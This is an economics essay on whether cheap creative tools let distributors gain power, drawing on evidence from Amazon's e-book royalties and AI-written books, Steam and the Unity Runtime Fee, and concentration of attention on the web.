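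Even books accepted by large publishers and available to shops usually sold poorly. Kristen McLean, an analyst at the sales-tracking service BookScan, examined about 45,000 new titles from ten large publishers to check a widely repeated claim from the trial that half of new books sell fewer than a dozen copies. The claim was exaggerated, since roughly 15% had sold fewer than 12 copies in the previous year, but about two-thirds had sold fewer than 1,000.

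The large publishers therefore depend on a small number of hits, as Waldfogel assumes in his model. They also own their old hits, much as the record labels do. A new author with a cheap tool can compete with next year's novels more easily than with a catalog that already has readers.

### Amazon's position

Reimers and Waldfogel cite an estimate by Good e-Reader, a trade blog, that Amazon has 68% of worldwide e-book sales, or 83% including its subscription service. Amazon doesn't publish its e-book sales, so this estimate is uncertain. The House antitrust subcommittee reported in 2020 that Amazon had more than half of American print book sales.

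Amazon led the e-book market before self-published authors arrived in large numbers, whereas the distribution view predicts that a store will gain control afterward. A federal court found that Amazon sold nearly 90% of e-books in 2009, when the Kindle store was two years old and self-published books had barely reached the bestseller lists. Self-publishing therefore can't have created Amazon's lead, though it may have helped Amazon keep it.

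Amazon also owns information that helps readers choose. Newspapers and magazines used to publish roughly 50,000 book reviews a year, with many books reviewed more than once. By 2014, users of Goodreads, a website Amazon had bought, had written 10 million reviews of 700,000 titles. Waldfogel calls this collection hard to imitate, which makes it a complementary asset in Teece's sense.

### What authors receive

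Amazon offers authors 35% or 70% of an e-book's price, according to its *Price Your Book*. It paid only 35% until 2010, when it introduced the 70% rate as Apple was preparing to open a competing bookstore. Since July 7, 2026, the higher rate has applied only to e-books priced from $2.99 to $12.99, according to Amazon's *eBook List Price Requirements*. The upper limit had been $9.99, according to Best Writing's *KDP Royalties Explained*.

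Under the old limit, an author earned $6.99 on a $9.99 e-book, before a delivery fee, but only $3.85 on one priced at $10.99. To earn $6.99 at the 35% rate, the author would have had to charge almost $20. The 2026 change gave authors more freedom to raise prices, the opposite of what the distribution view predicts.

The delivery fee also lets Amazon keep more than 30% of the price. In Amazon's example, a $2.99 e-book earns a royalty of $2.09, from which Amazon deducts $0.30 to deliver a two-megabyte file. The author receives $1.79, or 60% of the price.

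Breed, in *KDP Print, IngramSpark or both for 2026?*, a post on an authors' forum, reports that in June 2025 Amazon cut its royalty on paperbacks under $9.99 from 60% to 50%. A 250-page paperback costs $4.00 to print, which comes out of the author's share, so the author's income on an $8.99 copy fell by almost two-thirds, from about $1.39 to $0.50.

### The subscription service

Amazon's most restrictive terms come with its subscription service, which it called Kindle Unlimited until October 2026 and now calls Kindle+. Subscribers pay a monthly fee to read as much as they like from a large selection of books. Authors who want their e-books included have to enroll them in the KDP Select program and cannot sell them through Apple, Kobo or Barnes & Noble at the same time, according to the self-publishing blog Chapter. They can still sell print and audio editions anywhere.

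If most of an author's customers already use Amazon, the author may lose little income by giving up the other stores. The exclusivity rule hurts rival stores more, because they can't get those e-books even by offering the author a better royalty. A contract like this protects the leading store's network effects.

Amazon pays authors for each page subscribers read, using a shared fund that came to $67.0 million in one recent month. Chapter puts the rate in early 2026 at $0.004 to $0.005 a page. At that rate, an author earns $1.20 to $1.50 when a subscriber finishes a 300-page novel, compared with $1.79 from selling a $2.99 e-book. But a subscriber may try an unknown author whose book they would not have bought.

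Amazon decides how much money to put in the fund, so authors aren't guaranteed a fixed percentage. If the fund stayed the same and total reading rose by 20%, the payment per page would fall by about 17%. Audiobook payments now come from the same fund. Caron (2026) explains in *Kindle+ for Authors* that American subscribers can listen to audiobooks at no extra charge and that authors are paid for each page's worth of listening.

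Amazon also raised the royalty on audiobooks that authors sell exclusively through its audiobook service from 40% to 50%. Caron, who coaches self-published authors, expects the whole change to be neutral or good for authors who use it. The higher rate helps authors, but it also gives them another reason to avoid competing stores.

The evidence on terms is mixed. Amazon has raised e-book and audiobook royalties, cut royalties on cheap paperbacks, and tied some of its best opportunities to exclusivity. It doesn't report its profit from books, so researchers can't directly test whether distribution has taken a larger share of the industry's profit.

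### Books written with AI

Page-layout software saved authors work after they had written the book, while language models can do the writing for them. On Amazon, authors and publishers released 3.6 million e-books from 2020 to 2022 and 6.7 million from 2023 to 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026). Growth varied by genre, with peak monthly releases rising about ninefold in travel and fivefold in self-help between 2022 and 2025.

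Reimers and Waldfogel detected AI text in 30% of new e-books in 2023, 45% in 2024 and more than 60% in 2025. Books with AI text had about 61% fewer reader ratings than other books from the same category and month. Their average star ratings were also lower, so the shortage of ratings doesn't seem to be only because readers didn't notice them.

Like the first version, the revised study found no improvement among the biggest hits. In categories where the number of releases grew faster, only releases ranked below the top 200 each month became more popular.

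This helps explain why AI books raised consumer surplus from new releases by only about 7% in 2025, up from 0.4% in 2023 and 3.3% in 2024. The 2025 figure ranges from 3.2% to 9.8% depending on how easily readers will substitute one book for another, since one more thriller adds little for a reader who would have been almost as happy with an existing one.

Some AI books have still sold well. In 20% of the genre novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues sampled, AI wrote more than a quarter of the text. Those books earned 12.1% of sales around their launch and held 10% of the places in the top 5%. One sold 80,431 copies and brought in $643,000. By the second quarter of 2026, such books accounted for about a fifth of the sample's sales.

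Among novels without AI text, revenue per book fell in seven of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases. The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where AI had spread least and revenue per book rose by 35%. The sales lead of books without AI text over those with it was also about 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more titles were in Kindle Unlimited.

One explanation is that subscribers can try an AI-written novel at no extra cost, so it competes more easily for their reading time. But the study can't rule out other causes. For example, genres that suit Kindle Unlimited, such as romance, may also be the ones in which AI writes most convincingly.

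### New limits on who can publish

Amazon has responded mainly by limiting how fast people can publish. In September 2023, Publishers Weekly reported a maximum of three new titles a day. Amazon changed the limit to ten a week in 2025. *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* (Holloway, 2026) reports that Amazon reduced it to two a week in each format on September 21, 2026, so an author can still release the same two books as e-books, paperbacks and hardcovers.

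The new limit of 104 e-books a year will hold back people like Bill Johns, who, according to Krass in *AI-Assisted Writing*, has put 445 AI-written books on sale and was trying to add ten a week. It won't affect most authors who use AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues found 385 bylines that released more books with substantial AI text after their first, and even the most prolific typically published dozens a year. One person can use several pen names, so the limit may affect somewhat more people than those figures suggest.

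Amazon also requires authors to tell it when a book contains AI-generated text, but it doesn't pass this on to customers, who still have to judge a book by its description, sample and ratings. *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026), by Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing software, compared 94 archived copies of the rule with the current one and found no change since September 2023.

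Other companies have become stricter about what they accept. Kobo, a much smaller rival, turns down 45% of the titles people try to upload, and its chief executive, Michael Tamblyn, has said this gives staff more time for human authors. In 2026 the publisher Hachette canceled a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, after an outside analysis found that AI had written most of it. Amazon still doesn't require an editor's approval, but authors may now have to wait a week to publish a finished book.

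## Game engines: how much power did stores and toolmakers gain?

Game developers depend on their tools much more than novelists do. A novelist can switch word processors partway through a book, so companies that make writing software have little power over authors. A game engine, however, supplies part of the software inside the finished game, and moving a half-built game to another engine can mean redoing months of work. Engine makers, as well as stores, could therefore have power over game developers.

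### What an engine does

Before engines were common, studios wrote their own graphics, physics and sound software for each game. *Software Development Kits and Product Innovation* describes how *Doom*, a 1993 shooting game, kept its core software separate from its artwork, levels and rules. Other companies could license that software and build different games on it.

The same paper estimates that 29% of people who work on games have technical jobs, while 32% work on design, art, animation or music. An engine mainly reduces the technical work, much as home recording cut only one part of the cost of launching an artist. Ready-made artwork can save further work. Unity, which makes one of the two leading engines, runs a store where developers sell each other characters, scenery and other parts, and it keeps 30% of each sale. *Gaming the ecosystem* (Li and Nilausen, 2025) reports that about 62%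 of independent developers use 5 to 14 packs of such parts in a game.

Beginners can start with either of two rival game engines, Unity and Unreal, for free. Unity released its engine in 2005 and let developers use a basic version for free until they earned $100,000 a year. Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, made Unreal free to download in 2015 and normally charges 5% of what a game earns above $1 million.

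VG Insights' *The Big Game Engine Report of 2025* (2025) estimates how quickly developers on Steam, the largest store for PC games, adopted these engines.

| Engine | Releases, 2012 | Releases, 2024 | Copies sold, 2014 | Copies sold, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | 9% | 50% | 12% | 26% |
| Unreal | 17% | 28% | 13% | 31% |
| Other, mostly studios' own engines | 71% | 13% | 74% | 42% |

Unity is more common among small games and Unreal among large ones. But 46% of million-selling games used neither these two nor the smaller engines Godot and GameMaker, and most of those games still ran on studios' own engines.

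An engine with many users brings in more money for new features, which attract more users. Studios also prefer an engine that job applicants already know, and applicants learn the engine that most studios use. As a result, the tools that let thousands of people make games came mostly from two companies.

### How the stores opened

For years, the hardest step for game developers was getting permission to sell. After poor-quality games flooded the American console market and it collapsed in 1983, Nintendo required developers to get its approval before publishing on its machines. *Platformisation in game development* (Chia, Keogh and colleagues, 2020) describes how this moved power from developers to console makers, until digital stores gave developers another way to sell games in the 2000s.

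Valve launched Steam in 2003 and at first chose which games to sell on it. Valve's *Leading Platform for PC & Mac Games Continues Massive Growth* (2010) reported a catalog of just over 1,200 games. In 2012 Valve introduced Greenlight, which let players vote on which games to admit. In 2017 it replaced Greenlight with Steam Direct, which accepts almost any working game for a $100 fee. Valve returns the fee once the game has earned $1,000.

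Apple opened its App Store to outside developers in 2008 and kept 30% of their sales. Google's store took the same share. Both companies reviewed apps, but developers no longer needed a publisher. Even so, Li and Nilausen cite figures showing that the top 1% of mobile game publishers took 95% of revenue in the third quarter of 2019.

### Counting the new games

Trackers disagree about how many games Steam released in 2026 because they count different things.

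| Tracker | What it counts | 2026, to early December | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteamDB | Games | 30,527 | 21,167 (full year) |
| GaugeDB | Games, without playtests | 33,368 | 19,740 (to the same date) |
| Alinea Analytics | Games, demos and add-ons | over 74,000 | 47,000 (full year) |

The SteamDB figures come from Indie Tooling's *Steam passed 30,000 new games this year. Most of them won't matter* (2026), and the GaugeDB figures from its *Steam Replay 2026 Recap*. Growth from 2025 to 2026 was 44% by SteamDB's figures and 69% by GaugeDB's. They differ partly because SteamDB's figures cover all of 2025 but only eleven months of 2026. By SteamDB's count, only 1,711 games came out on Steam in 2014 and 9,625 in 2020.

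The Alinea totals come from VGC's *83% of Steam games released last month failed to hit 10 concurrent* (2026). The 83% covers 11,127 games, demos and add-ons released in November, of which only 1,925 ever had at least ten people playing at once. This exaggerates how many games failed, because people normally play an add-on inside the original game, where it has no player count of its own. Review counts are a fairer measure, and nearly half of the games released in 2025 had fewer than ten reviews at the end of the year.

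The low fee may also encourage people to release games with little chance of selling. GamesRadar+ reported an estimate that 40% of 2025 releases didn't earn back the $100 fee.

### How much of the growth comes from AI

Since January 2024, Valve has asked developers to disclose their use of generative AI. The share of new Steam games with a disclosure rose from 1.3% for 2023 releases to 20.1% for 2025 and 41.0% for 2026, according to GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures*. It reached 53% in November 2026, according to SteamDB data cited in Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026).

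Based on GaugeDB's percentages and release counts, we estimate that about 13,700 games with a disclosure have been released so far in 2026, up from about 4,000 by the same date in 2025. That increase accounts for roughly 70% of the growth in releases. The number of games without a disclosure also rose, by about a quarter.

A disclosure that a game used AI shows little about how much AI contributed. A developer who generated one background picture must disclose it, as must one who generated most of a game, and some developers who use AI may not disclose it. AI may also have lowered the cost of a game that would have been made anyway.

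Jo, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Entrant Game Developers*, examined whether AI had brought in new developers. They looked at the first Steam game of each of 50,545 developers, released between January 2018 and June 2025, and counted a developer as independent if that game had the "indie" tag. They predicted how many newcomers would arrive from 2024 on, based on the earlier pattern and the number of Steam users. The number of independent newcomers rose well above the prediction, while the number of other newcomers mostly stayed within the expected range.

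The researchers also sorted the disclosures by purpose. Developers most often used AI for images, followed by music, voices and code. Independents used it for similar purposes to other developers, but their games that used AI were especially likely to be tagged "short". This fits the idea that AI helps people with little money finish small games, since artwork is expensive.

But among games with the same tag, independents had about 15% lower odds of disclosing AI than other developers. If AI were the main reason for the surge in independents, they would probably have disclosed it more often. The timing also fits this explanation poorly, because image generators and chatbots were widely available by late 2022, more than a year before the surge. Valve rejected some games with AI artwork in 2023, so its new policy could have let in games that people had already made. The study has no sales data,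 so it can't show whether the newcomers earned anything.

### Who earns the money

GamesRadar+'s *Behold, "the whole story of Steam's economy in one picture"* describes an analysis of 99,206 paid games by the consultancy Totally Human Media. The top 1%, about 990 games, earned 84.5% of the games' lifetime revenue. Half earned well under $4,000, and more than 8,000 had no reviews.

Valve doesn't publish each game's sales, so the researchers estimated revenue by assuming 35 sales per review, all at the game's current list price. Using 20 or 50 instead would change every game's revenue by the same proportion and leave the top share at 84.5%. The share would change if popular games had more or fewer buyers per review than obscure ones, or if they sold at bigger discounts. The analysis also leaves out free games that earn money from in-game purchases, including Valve's own *Counter-Strike 2*.

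The analysis puts median revenue at about $1,728 for games released in 2026 and around $15,000 for those released in 2016. The 2016 games have had ten years to sell, so this comparison can't show how much a newcomer's prospects have worsened.

Valve's own figures are more encouraging. It reported that 5,863 games earned over $100,000 on Steam in 2025, up from around 3,000 in 2020 (Game World Observer, 2026). Many developers objected that the figure included games released in any year. In response, Carless (2026) estimated in *What Steam's 2026 biz update tells us about the ecosystem* that about 1,700 of them were new in 2025, or 8.5% of that year's releases, compared with about 1,300, or 7%, in 2024. A new game's chance of earning over $100,000 in its release year therefore improved slightly, even as the number of releases increased.

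The first half of 2026 was worse for new games. Alinea estimated that Steam's revenue grew 14.5% from a year earlier, to $11.1 billion. But TechSpot's *Steam just made $11 billion in the last 6 months* (2026) reports that only 21% of it came from games released in 2026, down from 27% for new games in the first half of 2025. Revenue from new games therefore fell from about $2.6 billion to $2.3 billion. A few large releases can shift a half-year's figures by hundreds of millions of dollars, so one decline doesn't establish a trend. Still, the decline suggests that most of the additional games added little to what players spent.

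Older games compete strongly with new ones because developers can keep improving them for years after release, which novelists and musicians rarely do with their work. Games released in 2025 received only 14% of playtime on Steam that year, and the median user played four games, according to Spilled's *Steam Replay 2025 shows only 14 percent of total playtime went to* (2025).

### Why independents have either 25% or 48%

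The research firm VG Insights put independents' share of Steam revenue at 48% for the first nine months of 2024, while another firm, Alinea, put it at 25% for 2025. The dollar amounts are closer. Game World Observer's *Indie games generated $4 billion in revenue on Steam in 2024* (2024) gives nearly $4 billion for the nine months in 2024, and WN Hub's *Indie projects generated a quarter of the total game revenue on Steam* (2025) gives $4.4 billion for nearly all of 2025. The percentages differ mostly because the firms divide by different totals for Steam revenue.

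VG Insights' *Global Indie Games Market Report 2024* (2024) counts only revenue from selling copies of games, which gives a total of about $8.3 billion. Alinea counts all game revenue, including in-game purchases, and its total is $17.7 billion. Large companies own most of the games that earn heavily from in-game purchases, so excluding those purchases raises the independents' share.

Free-to-play games explain only part of the gap. They brought in 22% of Steam's game revenue in 2025, according to WN Hub's *Alinea Analytics*. Even if independents made none of them, removing these games from Alinea's total would raise the independents' share to only about 32%. VG Insights also leaves out the extra levels, costumes and other items sold in paid games.

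The firms may also disagree about who is independent. VG Insights counts studios with up to a few hundred employees as independent if their budgets are far below those of the largest games, which typically cost over $100 million. *Black Myth: Wukong*, a borderline case made by a Chinese studio that no major publisher owns, earned around $1 billion in 2024. Moving $1 billion from the independents to the large studios in VG Insights' figures would cut the independents' share from 48% to about 36%.

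Finally, both firms' sales figures are estimates, and they cover different years. The trend under a single definition is more reliable than either firm's percentage. The consultancy Bain (2025), which counted *Wukong* with the large studios, found that independents' revenue from PC game sales grew 22% a year from 2018 to 2024, compared with 8% for larger studios. At those rates, independents' sales roughly doubled relative to those of larger studios.

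### What Steam charges

Valve originally kept about 30% of nearly every sale. In late 2018 it cut its share to 25% of a game's revenue between $10 million and $50 million, and 20% of revenue above $50 million (Fortune, 2018). Valve therefore keeps 23% of the revenue from a game with $100 million in sales, but still keeps 30% from a game with $1 million.

Small developers complained that they were subsidizing big ones, according to Windows Central's *New Steam policies allow successful developers to keep more revenue* (2018). Valve said that popular games brought in players who made Steam more valuable to everyone. Large publishers could also threaten to sell through their own stores, and several did.

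In *Skipping the storefront*, Bain credits Valve's fee cuts to Epic, which opened a rival store with a 12% fee. But Valve made the cuts a few days before Epic announced the store, so this explanation works only if Valve knew or guessed that the store was coming.

Carless (2026) estimates in *Revealed* that other companies' games earned $14.98 billion on Steam in 2025, and that Valve's 20% rate applied to 52% of that revenue. Valve kept about $3.54 billion, or 24% overall, and would have kept nearly $1 billion more at a flat 30%. On phones, the smallest sellers got the reduction instead. Apple and Google cut their rate to 15% on a developer's first $1 million a year after Epic sued them.

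Epic has gone further, charging nothing since June 2025 on a game's first $1 million of revenue each year and 12% after that. Yet players spent only $400 million on other companies' PC games in its store in 2025, according to Epic Games (2026). That is less than 3% of Carless's estimate for Steam, although Epic's figure leaves out payments that developers process themselves. If a game grossed $500,000 on Steam and sold in the same proportion in Epic's store, its developer would keep $350,000 from Steam and about $13,000 from Epic, even though Epic would take no fee.

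Developers can usually sell in both stores, so Steam's lead depends more on players already having their games and friends there than on contracts. Several publishers that tried to move players to their own stores have returned to Steam.

Steam's software determines which games players see and favors those that sell well in their first days, though Valve says it doesn't want to be a "tastemaker" and doesn't sell advertising on Steam. Indie Tooling advises developers to attract an audience before launch, since store traffic alone is no longer enough. In late 2026, Valve fell behind in checking games because of the volume of submissions. It canceled the February 2027 edition of Next Fest, an event where players try demos of upcoming games, to work on the backlog and on how the event shows games to players. The previous Next Fest had 7,300 demos.

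### The Unity Runtime Fee

On September 12, 2023, Unity announced that it would charge developers each time someone installed a game made with its engine. The fee was for Unity Runtime, the part of the engine installed with each game, which Unity had previously distributed for free. The fee was to start in January 2024 and apply to existing games as well as new ones.

A game would owe the fee only if it had earned at least $200,000 in the past 12 months and had at least 200,000 installs in total. The thresholds were higher for developers with paid subscriptions. Unity said 90% of its customers would pay no more than before. This is plausible, since only 9% of independent games on Steam had ever earned over $200,000 by 2020.

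An install doesn't always bring in money. Many phone games are free and make their money from ads, so they need people to keep playing. In a typical mobile game, only 3% of players are still there a month later. Suppose a free game had passed both thresholds, earned $250,000 in a year and gained another 2 million installs. At the highest rate, 20 cents an install, its developer would have owed $400,000, more than the game's revenue. The developer could have avoided this with a paid subscription, but only until the game reached the next threshold.

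Developers threatened to abandon Unity. A group of mobile game companies, including Azur Games and Voodoo, switched off Unity's advertising in their games until it changed the plan. This gave them unusual leverage because Unity gets more than 60% of its revenue from advertising, according to Li and Nilausen. The engine earns less directly, but it helps Unity find advertising customers.

A little over a week after the announcement, Unity capped the fee at 2.5% of a game's revenue. Its chief executive, John Riccitiello, left in October 2023. In September 2024, Unity canceled the fee. It also doubled the revenue limit for its free version to $200,000 and raised subscription prices by 8% for its Pro plan and 25% for large companies. Unity could therefore still charge its bigger customers more, as long as it used a form of pricing they already accepted.

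### Who could leave

Thousands of small developers protested against a fee that most would never have paid. Li and Nilausen, economists at the consultancy Compass Lexecon, attribute the protests to each developer's hope of making a hit. A developer with a 2% chance of owing $500,000 faces an expected cost of $10,000, even though they will most likely owe nothing.

Unity had reason to keep as many small developers as possible, because each mattered little on its own but Unity couldn't tell which would succeed later. Small developers also buy and sell assets in its store and train workers whom larger studios hire. The fee gave them all the same reason to consider other engines, so they could put pressure on Unity without organizing.

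A developer who had not started the next game could leave Unity with little trouble beyond learning a new engine. Godot was an obvious choice because it is free and its open-source license lets anyone copy and change the code, so nobody can later impose a fee on the existing version. Leaving was much more expensive for a studio partway through a project, or for one with a successful game to update, a trained staff and dozens of purchased parts that worked only in Unity. These studios also had the most to lose from the fee.

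A few studios switched engines anyway. Mega Crit had spent more than two years developing *Slay the Spire 2* in Unity before the announcement, then moved the game to Godot. The studio already had a hit, so it could absorb the extra development time more easily than most.

Developers did not leave Unity in large numbers the following year. Its share of Steam releases was 50% in both 2023 and 2024, according to VG Insights. The combined share of Godot and GameMaker, another engine popular with small studios, rose from 8% to 9%. The two engines accounted for 13% of games that sold fewer than 1,000 copies but only 1% of those that sold over a million. Godot was growing faster than the other small engines, but from a low starting point.

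Figures for 2024 can't show how many developers left Unity, because games often take several years to make and many begun in Godot after the revolt would not yet have come out. They do show that Unity dropped the fee before it had lost much of its share on Steam, so the threat of developers leaving was enough, at least when combined with the loss of advertising revenue.

### How the power divided

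The tools and open stores produced a lasting increase in the number of makers who earn something worthwhile, along with a much larger number who earn almost nothing. The $100,000 threshold is modest, however. After Steam takes its 30%, two people who spent a year on a game that earned $100,000 would each have $35,000 before taxes and other costs. Independents have gained on the large studios since 2018, which supports the optimists, but it isn't yet clear whether those gains will survive the much faster growth in releases that began in 2026.

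Steam has kept most of the PC market outside the largest publishers' own stores. It already had 30 million accounts by 2010, when it sold only 1,200 games, so the later flood of new games can't have created its lead. The same is true of Amazon and e-books. Steam's fees have also fallen for large games and stayed the same for small ones, whereas the distribution view predicts worse terms. Even so, access to players is worth far more than the engine. The developer of a game that earns $2 million on Steam and uses Unreal pays Valve $600,000 and Epic $50,000.

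Engines are the most concentrated part of the business by some measures. For 2024 releases, Unity's and Unreal's shares alone give an HHI of about 3,300. But Unity could not impose its fee, because developers could start new projects on other engines and its advertising customers could retaliate. Epic may end up in a stronger position. VG Insights expects Unreal's share of copies sold on Steam to reach 40% by 2030, as more large studios give up their own engines. A studio that has dismissed its engine programmers would need years to replace them if Epic raised its price.

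## Web publishing: did open standards keep attention dispersed?

A developer who wants to sell a game on Steam has to accept Valve's terms, but a web publisher doesn't need a store. Web pages use a public format called HTML, which any browser can display. The publisher registers a domain name (the site's address), rents space on a server, and can later move the site to another server without changing its address. If openness is enough to prevent control from returning, attention on the web should have stayed dispersed.

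Many people expected open standards to keep attention dispersed. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, wrote on one of its first pages that there would be "no top to the web", according to Greenwell (2019). In 1995 the technologist Nicholas Negroponte predicted that media empires would dissolve into "cottage industries".

### Free publishing software

At first people wrote web pages by hand in HTML. In the mid-1990s GeoCities began giving beginners free space for their pages, and from 1999 Blogger let them publish by typing into a form. By 2006 about 12 million Americans had a blog, according to surveys that the political scientist Matthew Hindman cites in a chapter of *The Hyperlinked Society* (2008).

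Movable Type was a popular blogging program until 2004, when its maker introduced a license that charged many people who had used it for free. Many of them switched to WordPress, which was free and open source. Switching was easier than it would later be for Unity's customers, because a blog is mostly text and its owner could export the posts and keep the same address. WordPress now runs about two-fifths of all websites.

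Some chokepoints remained even though the code was open. Most WordPress sites get updates and add-ons from WordPress.org, which the program's co-founder Matt Mullenweg controls. During a trademark dispute in 2024, Mullenweg blocked WP Engine, a large hosting company, from that service. A federal court ordered him to restore its access that December.

### Why links pile up

In *Power Laws, Weblogs, and Inequality* (2003), the internet writer Clay Shirky examined links to 433 blogs. The top 12 had 20% of the links and the top 50 had half. The blogs averaged 31 links each, but the median blog had only 15. No store or publisher had arranged this concentration. Shirky argued that it happens whenever many people choose freely among many options and their choices influence each other.

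Network researchers call one version of this process preferential attachment, in which pages with more links are more likely to gain new ones. Suppose page A has three links and page B has one, and each page's chance of getting the next link equals its share of existing links. After another 100 links, A will have 78 on average and B will have 26. Their average shares haven't changed, but the gap between them has grown from 2 links to 52. If page C now appears with one link, its chance of getting the next one is 1 in 105, compared with 1 in 5 if it had appeared at the start.

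The quality of the pages doesn't affect the outcome in this example. If A and B had started with one link each, every division of the next 100 links would have been equally likely, including all 100 going to one page. The same effect was weaker in the Music Lab experiment, since good songs rarely did badly.

Links were also spread more evenly across the 433 blogs on Shirky's list than his theory implied. He gave a simple rule that the blog in position N has 1/N as many links as the top one. Under that rule, the top two blogs would have about 23% of the links, but they had only 5%. But the list left out hundreds of thousands of other blogs, many of which probably had very few links.

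In *Power Laws, Blogs, Newspapers and Movies*, Marks objected that Shirky concentrated on the top few blogs, even though the ranking had no natural break between stars and everyone else. Shirky had already said there was no such break. He thought the inequality was "mostly fair", since starting a blog was free and popular bloggers would lose their readers if they stopped writing, but he expected newcomers to find it harder each year to attract readers.

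Links are spread more evenly among some kinds of website than others. Hindman's chapter discusses a study by Pennock and colleagues, in which over 90% of links followed a winner-take-all pattern in most of the categories covered. Photographers' websites were an exception. A couple getting married in Florida won't hire a photographer from Maine, so no photographer can serve the whole country.

### Where readers went

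Links don't measure readers directly, so Hindman also used records of website visits from 10 million American households, collected by the research company Hitwise. His manuscript *Voice, Equality, and the Internet* compares visits in February 2006 with the circulation of printed newspapers and magazines.

| | Number of outlets | Top 10 | Ranked 101–500 | Below 500 | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
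| News and media websites | 7,041 | 29% | 23% | 21% | 134 |
| Printed daily newspapers | 1,058 | 19% | 30% | 9% | 73 |
| Printed magazines | 653 | 27% | 31% | 2% | 123 |

The largest and smallest outlets had a bigger share of the audience online than in print, while those in between had a smaller one. Hindman called this the "missing middle". The growth of the smallest outlets supports Anderson's long tail, but the largest outlets also grew, which contradicts the idea that small ones grew at the expense of hits.

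News websites and newspapers differ in many ways, so Hindman also compared the same newspapers in print and online. Among roughly 200 of the largest American dailies, the top ten had 30% of print circulation but 42% of website visits. The HHI was 143 for print and 304 for the web.

An HHI of 304 is still very low, equivalent to 33 newspapers of equal size. National figures also don't reflect the local monopolies in print, where fewer than 1% of American dailies had a direct competitor in the same city. National concentration can therefore rise even as readers gain choice. Suppose 100 towns of equal size each have one newspaper. The national HHI is 100, although no reader has a choice. If the papers go online and half of all readers move to the same one, the HHI rises to about 2,500, but every reader can now choose among 100 papers.

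The web also removed only some of a newspaper's costs. Printing and distribution made up about a third of operating costs at Knight Ridder, which owned 32 American dailies in 2005. A newspaper still had to pay its reporters and editors, and a larger audience made those costs easier to cover. This fits Sutton's explanation of why bigger markets don't always support more newspapers.

### Were the new voices outsiders?

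Benkler thought that inequality among blogs mattered less than it seemed, because small sites could pass good material up to larger ones. In September 2006, an obscure blog posted suggestive emails that Congressman Mark Foley had sent to a teenage congressional page. A popular political blog linked to them three days later, and the next day ABC News, which had received copies more than a month earlier, reported the story.

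Hindman pointed out that the anonymous blogger worked for a large advocacy group, whose leaders had stopped him from taking the emails to the press. The web let him get around his employer and a broadcaster, but he was already a political professional.

The same was true of many popular bloggers. Hindman compared the 30 most-read political bloggers with 30 opinion columnists at four leading newspapers. Three-quarters of the bloggers had doctorates, compared with a fifth of the columnists, and a smaller proportion were women or members of ethnic minorities. These bloggers had reached large audiences without a newspaper hiring them, which supports Waldfogel's claim about outsiders, although they were hardly typical citizens.

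Hindman expanded his evidence into the book *The Myth of Digital Democracy*. In a 2009 review on Balkinization, a blog on law and politics, the reviewer accepted most of the evidence but objected mainly to the title, and thought "The Myth of Digital Media Equality" would have been more accurate. They disagreed partly about whether democracy requires people to have audiences of similar size or only a chance to speak.

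### From blogs to platforms

Hindman's later book *The Internet Trap* used daily traffic to the 300 largest sites from July 2005 to June 2008. The top ten were very stable, while sites below about 25th place frequently changed rank, according to a review in a library association journal. But three years is too short to show that the leaders were safe. MySpace was among the most-visited American sites in 2006, and Facebook overtook it in 2009.

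In *Evolution of diversity and dominance of companies in online activity*, McCarthy, Gong and colleagues (2021) counted links in more than 6 billion Reddit comments and 11.8 billion Twitter posts. The top ten domains' share of Reddit links rose from about 35% in 2006 to 60% in 2019. On Twitter, the top ten's share rose from about 50% in 2011 to 70% in 2019, even though the number of different domains linked each month almost doubled.

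Newer sites also stopped receiving links sooner. Just under 40% of domains that first appeared on Reddit in 2006 were still receiving links about five years later, compared with just over 3% of those that first appeared in 2015. Tougher competition is one possible reason. Another is that Reddit users linked to only about 1,000 domains a month in 2006, probably well-known ones, and later linked to many more, including obscure sites that were never likely to get a second link.

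McCarthy and colleagues conclude that one large company usually comes to dominate each function, such as search or online retail, while the number of functions keeps growing. But their figures on rising concentration cover all domains together, and within each function they followed only one of the most-linked companies and its top three rivals as of January 2017. As an example from search, they cite Cuil, which raised over $30 million and claimed to index more pages than Google but reached only 0.2% of searchers in July 2008 and closed in 2010.

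Figures for visits don't show the same increase. Xavier, in *The Web Unpacked*, estimated in 2024 that the top 116 domains received about a third of all web traffic. In Hindman's 2006 data, the top 50 sites already had 35%. The two aren't directly comparable, because Hindman measured American households, while Xavier measured the whole world, where people use sites in many languages. Neither counts time spent in phone apps, and including it would probably make the largest companies look more dominant.

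Researchers count YouTube as one domain, so a link to a video there counts toward YouTube's share whether a television network or a teenager made the video. When people who would once have published on their own sites move to YouTube or Facebook, distribution becomes more concentrated, but attention may still be spread across just as many creators.

### Search and social networks

An open format lets anyone publish a page but doesn't help readers find it. Search engines began to do this in the 1990s, and social networks did too in the 2000s. In Hindman's 2005 data, smaller political websites depended more on search engines, which supplied 43% of visits to those ranked 101 to 120 but 18% of visits to the 20 largest.

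Google closed its Spanish news service in December 2014 because a law required such services to pay publishers. The economists Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jenő Pál compared people who had used the service with similar people who had not. They found that the closure reduced users' visits to news publishers by about 10%. Small publishers suffered most of the loss, while large ones had no significant decline. The service had therefore been bringing readers to small publishers, which also gave Google power over them.

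Google's choices can benefit large outlets too. A box called Top Stories appears above the ordinary results for many news searches. 24/7 Wall St.'s *This Is How Google Shapes People's Attention to the News* (2019) quotes a researcher's "very rough estimate" that appearing there increased Google's referrals to CNN by 24% and to NPR by 3.7%. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024) found that search results in Brazil, Britain and the United States favored a limited number of news outlets. An engine that ranked pages by quality or popularity could produce the same pattern, so this finding doesn't by itself show unfair treatment.

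Google also used Top Stories to influence how publishers built their pages. From 2016 to 2021, articles generally had to use AMP, a format Google developed, to appear in Top Stories on phones. AMP pages loaded quickly but gave publishers less control over design and advertising. Publishers could still use ordinary web pages, but they risked losing readers.

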